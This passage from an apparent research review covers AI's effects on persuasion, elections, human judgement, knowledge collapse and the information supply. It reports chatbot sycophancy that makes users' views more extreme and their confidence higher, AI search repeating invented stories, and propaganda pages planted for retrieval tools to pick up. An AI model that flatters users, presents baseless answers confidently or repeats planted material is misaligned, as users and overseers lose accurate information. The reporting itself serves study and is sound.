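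In *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (2025), Rathje and colleagues similarly found that brief conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's political views more extreme and made people more certain of them, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. Participants saw the agreeable chatbot as unbiased, but it made their views more extreme mainly by presenting facts from one side. It may therefore change views through the same mechanism as deliberate persuasion.

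Persuasion studies usually measure the average movement towards one side, so they could miss a chatbot that pushes users further apart by agreeing with each of them. Suppose one user rates a policy at 40 and another rates it at 60. After each talks to a chatbot that agrees with them, their ratings move to 35 and 65. The average is still 50, so the study would report no effect, although the gap has grown from 20 points to 30.

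The increase in certainty may matter more for catastrophic risk than the polarisation, because an official who asks a chatbot to review a failing plan needs to hear that it is failing.

### From a paid survey to an election

The experiments measured persuasion under conditions unusually favorable to it. Participants in the 2026 study earned about £12 an hour and spent a median of 14 minutes in each conversation about policy. Nobody argued the other side. In a campaign, people can close the chat window, and the opposing party can run its own chatbots.

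Most of the effect also wears off. In the 2025 study, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study's follow-up, five to ten months later, AI's effect on the opinions of those who replied had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect on opinions was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on donations.

Suppose an election campaign persuades one voter in twenty to have a single conversation of this kind, with the same effect. Average opinion across the electorate would rise by about 0.65 points that day, but by only 0.1 points if the conversation took place several months before the vote. Most of that would cancel out if the other party reached as many people with an equally good model. These figures measure opinion, not votes, and an even smaller shift could still decide a very close race. But the number of people a campaign can reach limits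 its effect at least as much as the persuader's skill does.

That limit would matter less if voters sought out AI themselves, and some already do. In a survey of American voters reported in The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026), one in five planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot. About twice as many had already received election information from an AI search summary, though only 1% called AI their most credible source of it. Consultants now advise candidates on how to influence what chatbots say about them.

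### The 2026 midterms

The American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were the first with AI-made advertising on a large scale. The broadcaster CNA reported that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted close to 300 such ads. Spending on them came to more than $187 million, up from about $50,000 in 2024. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans.

Some of the ads were realistic. One, described in The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026), showed James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, reading out posts he had written years earlier, in a video he never recorded. Others were closer to cartoons. Salon's *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026) includes one in which a fake Anthony Fauci ran around a state fair with a huge syringe.

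Talarico won, as did Abdul El-Sayed in Michigan, whom another fake video showed laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". Democrats did well across the country. Kotran (2026) notes in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* that, by late October, Harvard's Ash Center had found no standout case of deepfakes significantly misleading a particular group of voters. Foreign operations also seem to have had little reach. CNA reports that three networks of accounts linked to China got most of their attention from within their own circles.

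Strategists interviewed after the vote agreed that AI-generated political ads had not moved voters in any memorable way, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). In March, before the vote, strategists and experts had told Reuters that such ads appeared to be effective. Both groups were giving their judgement, but the later group knew the result.

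The election results can't separate the effect of the ads from the national mood, because nearly all of the spending supported one party and voters were already turning against it. If an ad gained a candidate one point in a race he lost by five, the result wouldn't show it. No one can credit AI with Ken Paxton's victory over John Cornyn in the Texas Republican primary either, although an ad supporting Paxton had shown Cornyn dancing with a Democrat. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, describe a meeting of researchers held days before the vote and conclude that fundamental questions about the technology's effectiveness are still open.

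### Small effects, or the wrong place to look?

The simplest conclusion is that AI has had little effect on elections so far. Campaigns spent heavily, and the many people who looked for damage found little. This fits what political scientists already knew about advertising, that most ads change few minds. It is also good evidence against the prediction that cheap deepfakes would quickly overwhelm elections.

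It is weak evidence about persuasive conversation, because almost all the ads were one-way messages. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. Campaigns reportedly now use AI to exchange texts with voters, but the midterm results can't show what effect those exchanges had.

Elections may also be among the hardest places for any persuader to succeed, because voters have party loyalties, hear from both sides and often have months to forget a conversation. AI should do better on subjects that people know little about and hear only one side of. There is some support for this in the 2026 study, where AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Some harms would not appear in election results, such as a gradual loss of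 trust in institutions, which one researcher told CNA was the bigger threat.

This second argument has a weakness, since anyone can defend a theory by saying that the evidence is somewhere else. Testing it requires saying where to look, and one place is small groups of people who make a decision soon after consulting an AI system. If an official reads a chatbot's case for a contract in the morning and signs it in the afternoon, the effect has little time to fade, and no campaign has to reach millions of people. The same is true of an engineer deciding whether an AI system is safe to release, if that system is explaining its own test results.

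But officials and engineers usually know their subject, which should make them harder to persuade, and they have colleagues who can object. The participants in these experiments were members of the public recruited online, and most of them had little at stake. Researchers could fairly easily repeat the experiments with civil servants or safety auditors, using decisions like the ones they make at work. The existing studies also don't show whether the effects of daily conversations with the same chatbot add up over months or whether each one wears off.

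## What happens to human judgement when people hand their thinking to AI?

People in persuasion experiments usually start with an opinion that a chatbot tries to change. In daily life, people often ask a chatbot for an opinion before forming their own. The effect on their reasoning then depends on how much of the thinking they hand over.

### Tasks, judgements and beliefs

Someone who asks a chatbot for a list of nearby supermarkets and their prices has offloaded a task. If they ask which one is best, they have also offloaded a judgement, because the answer depends on how much they care about price, quality and distance. If they then shop there for years, believing it is the right place for them mainly because the chatbot recommended it, they have offloaded a belief.

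In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) set three conditions for belief offloading: the person holds the belief at least partly because of the AI's answer, acts on it or reasons from it, and continues to do so after the conversation ends. They contrast this with delegation, in which someone asks an AI to collect the arguments for and against a policy but makes up their own mind. Some offloaded beliefs lead to others. For example, a person who lets a chatbot decide which news sources are reliable may then accept whatever those sources report.

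People have always taken most of their beliefs from others, such as parents, teachers, doctors and newspapers, but many more people now depend on the same few systems. A million teachers make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, whereas an update to one popular chatbot could shift millions of people in the same direction. Guingrich and colleagues offer a set of concepts for belief offloading but don't measure how often it happens, and the experiments so far are mostly about tasks and judgements.

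### Taking the AI away

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 American adults. In the first, participants worked through fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the solutions, so they could get an answer just by typing "answer?". After twelve problems the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more alone. The people who had used the AI solved 57% of these, against 74% in the control group. They also skipped 20%, against 11%, although there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

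Part of that gap may have come from the study's design. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying its answers. In the second trial, the researchers tested everyone before introducing the AI and gave the control group a sidebar that was also later removed. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6 (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping could have been chance. In the third trial, which used reading-comprehension questions, the gap was 13 points (76% against 89%), and the AI group skipped more questions (8% against 1%).

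How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second trial, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about as many as the control group. Participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated, though the groups had done about equally well beforehand. Liu and colleagues also cite a high-school mathematics experiment by Bastani and colleagues, in which practising with GPT-4 lowered students' later unaided scores, but a version designed to tutor did less harm.

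By the final test, the control group had practised on about a dozen problems that many in the AI group had not worked out themselves. The trials are therefore better evidence that people don't learn a skill when AI does their exercises than that they lose a skill they already have. This is more worrying for students than for experienced professionals. The final test also came immediately after the practice, so nobody knows whether the difference would have lasted until the next day.

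### Saying "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants, on how people decide whether they know enough to answer a question. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so the chatbot used in the experiments almost always got them wrong.

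In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%. When correct answers earned no money, people with AI got 9.2% of the questions right, against 27.5% for people without it. Since people with AI answered more questions and got fewer right, some of them must have given the AI's wrong answers to questions they would have got right on their own. Even so, they rated their confidence at 76 out of 100 on average, compared with 30 for people without AI.

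Financial incentives helped only a little. In one experiment, participants earned ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one. Those without AI declined 41% of the questions and got 27% right, while those with AI declined 8% and got 16% right. At those rates, the average person would lose about 3 cents over six questions without AI and 36 cents with it, but would lose nothing by declining every question. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared unprompted, as in a search summary, and participants with no money at stake declined only 1% of the questions.

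Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was bad. But someone who has found chatbots reliable on other subjects may have had good reason to trust this one. Newer models often answered most of the film questions correctly, and the experiments don't show whether people would defer as much to an AI that was usually right, or whether that would harm them. They do show that when a chatbot gives an answer it has no basis for, users' own doubts offer little protection. That could matter a great deal in a laboratory or an intelligence agency, where people often take a second look at something because they don't know what it is.

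### What happens to experts

AI may erode the skill even of experts, who have years of practice to fall back on. The best-known study of this is by Budzyń and colleagues, in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, and the review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence. Budzyń's study covered nineteen experienced doctors at four Polish centres who began using software that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648.

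This before-and-after comparison had no control group, so a change in the mix of patients or in the season could explain some of the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against attributing the drop to AI alone.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) then followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with similar software. Among the six experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but after adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was no better or worse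 than their first. These results are compatible with a modest lasting loss among the experienced doctors, but hard to reconcile with one as large as the Polish drop.

Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Doctors who are used to software pointing out polyps may look less carefully when it is switched off, then recover the habit after they stop using it altogether. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the software, since it didn't help them find more polyps. Every doctor in the Norwegian trial had done at least 100 colonoscopies beforehand, so the trial can't show how AI affects doctors who learn with it from the first day.

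### How often it happens in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of dependence in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week of December 2025. Several of the researchers, including Sharma and McCain, worked at Anthropic or other AI research groups. The team used AI models to rate each conversation for three dangers: that the user would form false beliefs, let the AI settle moral questions, or let it make personal decisions that ought to reflect the user's own values.

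| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for false beliefs | 0.076%, about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had in fact taken on a false belief | 0.048%, about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018%, about 1 in 5,600 |
| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three, in talk about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
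| The same, in talk about software | Under 1% |

At these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for false beliefs. The most common cause was the chatbot agreeing too readily with what a user already thought. Some users asked dozens of times in one conversation for romantic messages to send word for word, and some who had sent such messages later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favourably than average. Such conversations also seem to have become more common during 2025, but the evidence comes only from conversations that users sent in as feedback, and the kind of person who sends feedback may have changed.

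The true rates of harm could be higher, because someone who acts on bad advice may never return to the chat to mention it. The ratings are also rough. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale, but the headline figure counts only the top level, so errors of one level can change it. There is also no comparison group, and some of these users might have sent messages they regretted without AI, on the advice of a friend.

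Skills could be widely lost even though these rates are low, because Sharma and colleagues deliberately leave out any loss that doesn't affect how well people understand the world or live by their values. Their example is a navigator who has GPS and forgets how to steer by the stars. That loss may not matter to the navigator, and it matters to everyone else only if the GPS fails and nobody remembers the old method.

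### How private convenience can shrink a shared stock

Andrew Peterson uses the term "knowledge collapse" for the "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to people (quoted in *Narrowing the Horizon*, 2026). In his model, people choose between a full search and a cheaper AI answer that covers common views well but leaves out rare ones. As more people choose the AI answer, public knowledge narrows, and later generations start from that narrower base. How much it narrows depends on how much cheaper the AI is and how quickly people notice what they are missing.

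*RAG Collapse* (2026) describes how this could happen without any AI-written text. A journalist asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and writes an article about them. A tool for detecting AI writing would find nothing, but the list came from the AI and will reach everyone who draws on the article. Journalists who all read Google's top results already converge on similar content, but AI makes it much cheaper to produce such articles in bulk. This problem differs from model collapse, which arises when developers train AI models on the output of earlier ones.

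In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) are concerned more with the amount of knowledge than with its range. They assume that good decisions need both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own circumstances. An investor, for example, needs to know about shares and bonds, but also about their own income, plans and tolerance for risk (Stone Center, *AI and Collective Knowledge*, 2026). People usually learn both at once, and in doing so add a little to the general knowledge that everybody shares. When AI gives good personal advice, people lose much of their reason to study, and they stop adding to that shared knowledge.

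A small invented case shows why sensible people might let this happen. Suppose 100 people share a stock of general knowledge, *K*, that starts at 1,000 units. A tenth of it goes out of date each year, and each person who studies adds one unit, so 100 students keep it level. What a person gets out of their decisions in a year is:

*value = K × q − cost of studying*

Here *q* measures how well the person fits general knowledge to their own situation. Studying gives a *q* of 0.8 but subtracts 100 from the payoff. AI gives 0.75 with no deduction, and guessing gives 0.2. Before AI arrives, everyone studies, because studying has a net payoff of 700 and guessing has a payoff of 200. Once AI arrives, everyone switches to it, because its payoff is 750.

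| Years since AI arrived | Stock | Value with AI | Value from studying | Value from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 750 | 700 | 200 |
| 1 | 900 | 675 | 620 | 180 |
| 5 | 590 | 443 | 372 | 118 |
| 10 | 349 | 262 | 179 | 70 |
| 18 | 150 | 113 | 20 | 30 |

After one year everybody is worse off than before AI, yet using AI is still each person's best choice. Someone who went back to studying in the first year would give up 50. The unit they added would be worth about 74 to the other 99 people in the following year alone, but they have no way to make the others compensate them. By year 18 the community has passed a tipping point. Even if AI disappeared, people would rather guess than study, because so little general knowledge is left to build on.

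A worse AI, with a *q* of 0.65, would have done no damage, because it would have offered 650 and everyone would have kept studying. Acemoglu and colleagues also conclude from their much richer model that better AI advice can leave people worse off beyond some level of accuracy. Stone Center describes the resulting policy as a temporary moratorium on AI agents while the stock recovers, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, calls this politically infeasible.

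### Where the models could be wrong

The collapse in the invented case depends on assuming that only people who study add to the stock. If AI systems or paid researchers added 100 units a year, the stock would stay at 1,000 and everybody would keep the extra 50. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* disputes the same assumption in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues. The assumption looks harder to defend as AI takes on more research.

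Everyone in the example is also identical and switches at once. If half of them went on studying, because they enjoyed it or their jobs required it, the stock would settle at 500. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins makes a related objection to the original model, which has no overlapping generations and no differences in what people want. Real communities have older members who pass on what they know, and Robbins argues that including them would change the original paper's main results on stability.

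The most important unknown is how readily people stop making an effort as AI improves. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* points out that nobody has measured this, though experiments offer hints. When nothing was at stake, most of Liu and colleagues' AI users asked directly for the answers. When Marcoccia and colleagues paid people for accuracy, they consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. But these experiments used fractions and film trivia, so they are a poor guide to whether someone will still bother to learn medicine.

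The same critique cites a 25% fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. This fits the model's prediction that people will first share less, but it doesn't show that programmers know less, since many may now be getting good answers in private.

Acemoglu and colleagues also find that better ways of pooling what people learn make a collapse less likely. In the example, 50 students could maintain the whole stock if each student's discoveries spread well enough to add two units instead of one. The design of the pooling matters, though. In a companion model, described in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues find that replacing specialised local AI systems with a single global one makes learning worse on at least one subject.

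Another possible safeguard is for people to relearn things for themselves when a copied answer fails. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that copying need not make a population better off, even when it is easier than learning at first hand, because copiers do well only while enough others are still learning that way. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues that add an AI system trained on the population's average belief. Copying still left the population no better off, except when people relearned things after a failure. People can do this only if they notice the failure, which is easy with a recipe but hard with a forecast for 2050.

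### Haven't tools always done this?

The fear that tools weaken thinking is at least as old as Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates tells of a king who objects that writing will make people forgetful. People probably did memorise less once they could write, but they could also do geometry and keep accounts on a scale that memory alone would never have allowed. In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) summarise a long tradition in cognitive science which holds that tools reorganise mental work and let people specialise, often without any overall decline. They think generative AI differs from earlier tools because it also explains, weighs evidence and recommends what to do, which are the skills people would need to supervise it. They see the danger as handing over these skills without deciding what people should still do for themselves.

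Societies have lost useful knowledge when they stopped needing it for a while, although the historical record on writing and calculators is reassuring. The Royal Navy largely eliminated scurvy around 1800 by giving sailors lemon juice. In the 1860s it switched to West Indian limes, which contain much less vitamin C. Hardly anyone noticed that the limes were less effective, because steamships had made voyages too short for scurvy to develop. When the disease returned on polar expeditions, doctors blamed tainted meat, and researchers didn't work out the real cause until the twentieth century.

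Much of the evidence about AI fits both the view that people are harmlessly reorganising their work and the view that their abilities are declining. Someone who has come to rely on a calculator will also do worse if it suddenly disappears, so the trials by Liu and colleagues and the Polish study can't settle which view is right. If people are reorganising their work, they should use the effort they save to get better at something else, above all at catching the AI's mistakes. In the film experiments, people with AI rarely caught its errors, which counts against reorganisation, but they had little chance to learn how in a single session on trivia. The Norwegian trial counts against lasting decline in people who already have a skill.

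The studies are also far too short to test the claim about society, which concerns decades. Participants in the randomised trials used AI for about fifteen minutes, and the Norwegian trial took less than four years. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unaided detection rates held up, although they might have improved anyway with practice. Over decades, people who have never worked without AI will replace those who learned their professions before it.

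A teaching hospital could test part of this by randomly assigning new doctors to train with or without AI, and some years later giving both groups cases in which the AI is wrong. If the doctors who trained with AI caught as many errors as the others, that would be strong evidence for reorganisation, at least in that speciality. The trial wouldn't show whether the medical profession as a whole was learning less, because that depends on how many doctors discover and publish findings that aren't already available from the AI.

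## What happens to the shared supply of information, and to trust in it?

When a doctor publishes a finding, it joins a shared supply of information that other doctors, journalists and AI systems can draw on. False claims join it too. Somebody writes one, websites copy it, a search engine or chatbot picks it up, and a reader decides whether to believe it. AI changes each of these steps, and may also change whether anyone can afford to do the original work.

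### How an invented event gets its citations

A fluent, detailed article used to take effort to write, so it was at least weak evidence that somebody had looked into the subject. AI can now produce one with almost no human effort. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* cites an estimate that AI wrote at least part of about 9% of recent American news articles. Many of those articles may be accurate, but readers can no longer tell from the prose how much work went into them.

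In 2025 Lily Ray, who works on how websites appear in search results, asked the AI search engine Perplexity for the latest news in her field. As she recounts in Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop*, the answer described a "Perspective" update that Google had supposedly made to its ranking system that September. There had been no such update, and Perplexity's two sources were AI-written posts on marketing agencies' blogs. Other sites had repeated the story, and months later chatbots were still describing how the update had changed search. Ray's working theory is that one AI-written article includes a made-up detail, automated sites copy it, and AI search tools then find it on enough pages to treat it as fact.

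As a test, in January 2026 she published an AI-written article about another imaginary update, adding that Google had approved it between slices of leftover pizza. Within 24 hours Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, were presenting the update as real, although her site was the only source. ChatGPT repeated the story but noted that it didn't match Google's official announcements. A BBC journalist got similar results when he claimed, on a personal site with few visitors, to be the best technology journalist at eating hot dogs. Claude was the only chatbot he mentioned that didn't present his claim as true.

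Copying can mislead even a careful reader who counts sources. Suppose a site has a 50% chance of carrying a story if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. Each site that independently decides to carry the story then multiplies the odds that it is true by five. If the odds start at 100 to 1 against, five independent sites bring them to about 31 to 1 in favour. If the five sites copied one another, they count as one source, and the odds are still 20 to 1 against. American analysts faced a version of this problem over Iraq, when several agencies relied on the same informant.

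Links in an AI answer don't offer much protection either. Li and Aral (2025) found in a randomised experiment that reference links made people trust AI search more, even when the links were wrong. Search Engine Journal cites a *New York Times* investigation in which Google's AI Overviews were accurate 91% of the time, but 56% of the correct answers linked to pages that didn't fully support them, up from 37% with an earlier model. Ray calculates from the error rate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and a 9% error rate would make 51 million of those answers wrong, but this assumes that every search produces an overview and is as hard as the test questions.

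The same thing can happen in science. SEE Check, a fact-checking network, describes an invented disease, "Bixonomania", that gained credibility as both machines and people cited it. If nobody had exposed it, more papers could have cited the first, making the disease seem to have several independent sources.

### Planting material for chatbots to find

Ray's false story spread without anyone intending to deceive, but propagandists can exploit the same weakness. Most AI search tools look up web pages before they answer, so someone who controls those pages can influence the answer without changing the model.

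Researchers at the think tank Demos tested this in 2026 using ten articles from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary force, founded it in 2021, and the United States and the European Union have imposed sanctions on it. The researchers took 50 claims from the articles, including one that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers into meat products. They turned the claims into 600 questions in English, French and German and put each one to five models, collecting 3,000 answers.

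Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that 52% of the chatbots' answers rejected or rebutted the propaganda claims to some degree. Another 16.6% served the propagandists' purpose by endorsing a claim, repeating it uncritically or treating it as one side of a legitimate debate. The remaining 30.9% discussed the topic without warning the user about the source.

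According to Al Jazeera's *باحثون للجزيرة نت*, Grok 4.20 gave a full rebuttal in more than half of its answers, while Mistral Small rarely exposed the material as misleading. GPT-4.1 mini lent the foundation credibility most often, in 12% of its answers. Gemini and Claude rebutted many of the claims but often did not mention the Russian campaign behind them.

These percentages don't show how often ordinary users encounter propaganda. flyingpenguin's blog post *Haversack of RAG* objects that the researchers asked leading questions about made-up stories, and few people ask a chatbot about corpses in meat products unless they have already heard the claim. The 3,000 answers also covered only 50 claims, so a different choice of claims might have changed the result noticeably. OpenAI pointed out that it had retired its model in the study, which had been available only to developers. Mistral said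 its finished product has safeguards that the raw model lacks.

It is also unclear whether anyone built the foundation's pages to influence AI. *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) cites as evidence that 98% of the pages Miller's team audited set no limit on how much text AI crawlers could extract. But many ordinary sites let crawlers in too, so that figure needs a comparison group. The finding that 437 different links led back to the same operation is more worrying, because the links made one source look like many. More than 50 companies already sell services that make a client's material more likely to appear in AI answers, and a government could hire people with the same skills.

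Earlier studies disagreed even more. The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* compares two 2025 studies of Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin sites. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Academic researchers who responded to that study put the figure at around 5% and found that the failures clustered in "data voids", subjects with little reliable material. They saw little evidence that the network had deliberately trained the chatbots to repeat its claims.

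Propaganda can also enter a model through its training data, though less reliably. In DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), researchers got one of Meta's models to reproduce, almost word for word, an article about biological laboratories from the Russian broadcaster RT. But they couldn't recover anything from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, even though a public web archive that many developers use held nearly 10,000 of its pages.

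### Does AI-written text ruin the next generation of models?

If the web fills up with AI-written text, developers will train new models partly on the output of old ones. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality and variety model collapse. Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 documents, one of which describes a rare disease. It then generates 1,000 documents to train the next model, each with a one in 1,000 chance of describing that disease. There is a 37% chance that none of them does, and if so, the next model and every later one will have no information about it. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, show that without human data the output eventually shrinks to a single outcome (here, one of the original documents), and that each outcome's chance of being the one left equals its original share.

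However, the disease stays in the training data if the developer keeps the 1,000 original documents and adds the new ones. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that many of the most alarming studies assume developers throw away all their data after each round, which real developers have no reason to do. They also found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, and the same model can count as collapsed under one definition and healthy under another.

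This helps explain why some results seem to contradict each other. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable when synthetic data fully replaces real data, but no longer inevitable when even 1% of the data is real. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. These results may both be right, because a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse. According to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), researchers disagree about whether keeping the old data prevents collapse or only delays it, and some think each round of training also needs fresh human data. How much it would need is an open question, which Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues try to answer mathematically in *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026).

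Experiments suggest that the kind of synthetic text matters too. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures of text. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third AI-rephrased web pages and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same performance five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. AI-written textbooks were less useful, and models trained on a mixture that was two-thirds textbooks did worse than those trained on ordinary text. One plausible reason is that a rephrased page keeps information from its human author, whereas a generated textbook contains only information the model had already learned. But the experiments used small models and only one round of training for each, so they can't show what happens after ten rounds.

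AI-written text therefore seems unlikely to make frontier models useless, since developers can keep their archives, filter what they add and test the result before releasing it. Schaeffer and colleagues take the loss of rare knowledge more seriously, because a model can lose information about minority languages or unusual diseases while its average score stays high. Archives also can't supply new information. A complete collection of human writing up to 2022 contains nothing about a disease that appears in 2030, so someone will have to investigate it and publish what they find.

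### Who pays for the original work?

Search engines used to send readers to the sites they listed. Those readers saw advertisements, bought subscriptions or, on Wikipedia, sometimes stayed to correct a mistake. An AI summary can give readers the answer without their visiting the site. In an early 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of American adults said they read such summaries, according to *Ambiente de informação deve piorar no mundo, alertam especialistas* (2026).

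Pew tracked people's browsing in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of the searches that produced an AI summary and 15% of those that didn't. Part of the difference may arise because Google tends to show summaries for simple questions, which people might have settled from the results page even without a summary.

A fall of that size could make investigations unprofitable. Suppose a newspaper spends £20,000 on an investigation that attracts 500,000 visits, each worth 6p in advertising. It earns £30,000, a profit of £10,000. If AI summaries take half the visits, it earns £15,000 and loses £5,000. Rewriting press releases with AI might still be profitable, because it costs almost nothing. The paper would then publish as many articles as before but no new investigations, so AI tools would no longer have that reporting to summarise.

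The Forum on Information and Democracy (2026) argues that AI is disrupting the economic conditions that sustain the media. The size of the effect is hard to isolate because newspapers were losing advertising to the internet long before chatbots existed, and some now earn money by licensing articles to AI companies. A United Nations scientific panel wrote cautiously in July 2026 that AI-mediated news "may also affect the financial sustainability of journalism" (quoted in The Sociable, *AI erodes information integrity, weakens shared reality required for public trust*, 2026).

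Reference sites depend on volunteers and recruit most of them from their readers. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views on Wikipedia had fallen by about 8% in a year, and attributed the drop partly to AI answers and partly to people looking for information on video apps. Fewer readers could mean fewer editors and donors for Wikipedia, which AI answers often depend on.

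The loss of contributors is clearer at Stack Overflow. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who measured the 25% fall in activity there after ChatGPT's release, found that experienced users had cut back about as much as beginners. If AI had only replaced repetitive questions, beginners should have accounted for most of the fall. When programmers work out a solution in a private chat, the next person with the same problem can't find it.

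### What readers believe

The final step is the reader's judgement. In 2026, the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a Swiss-based group of more than 500 researchers, published a synthesis of the experiments on that judgement. The synthesis combines 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants, according to the Social Science Research Council's *The Persuasive Risks of Generative AI Misinformation and the Evidence on Countermeasures*.

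Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, report that people in more recent studies judge AI-made images, including deepfakes, to be less credible than people in older studies did. They describe the opposite trend for text, with people now often rating false AI-written text as more accurate and believable than the truth. This may be because people have learned to look for flaws such as strange hands in pictures, while false text has no equivalent sign.

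The trends come from different experiments that used different fakes, so they don't track whether the same people became warier of images or less wary of text. People may also look more carefully in an experiment than they would while scrolling. In March 2026 Gérard Araud, a former French ambassador to Israel, shared a fake video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv. Most of the research comes from the United States and Western Europe, and it mostly tested fixed passages of text, which are less persuasive than conversation.

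The panel also compared countermeasures and found that the most reliable was giving people brief information before they saw a falsehood, such as an explanation of how AI generates text, a reminder that it makes mistakes or a prompt to think about accuracy. This reduced the credibility of falsehoods by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations, enough to move someone with an average level of belief to between the 43rd and 33rd percentiles. Labels on AI-made content also helped on average, but their effects varied so much that the panel advises against relying on them alone.

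Greater doubt about false information is good only if people still believe what is true. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues showed people videos about how AI tools can produce political disinformation or art. Afterwards, participants called more news stories false but were no better at telling true stories from false ones. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments, with 1,223 participants, in which an advance warning reduced trust in AI-generated information generally but didn't significantly reduce the influence of a particular misleading article. Correcting the article afterwards reduced its influence, but only the warning and the correction together removed that influence entirely.

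### When people doubt everything

Suppose a reader sees 1,000 news stories, 900 of them true, and believes 80% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones. A campaign about deepfakes then makes the reader more suspicious but no better at telling true stories from false ones, so they now believe 65% of the true stories and 24% of the false ones.

| | Before the campaign | After it |
|---|---|---|
| True stories the reader rejects | 180 | 315 |
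| False stories the reader believes | 40 | 24 |
| Total mistakes | 220 | 339 |

The reader avoids 16 false beliefs but loses 135 true ones. At these rates, general suspicion reduces the number of mistakes only if at least about half of stories are false. The two kinds of mistake may not be equally serious, but a person who dismisses a real evacuation order is in as much danger as one who believes a false all-clear.

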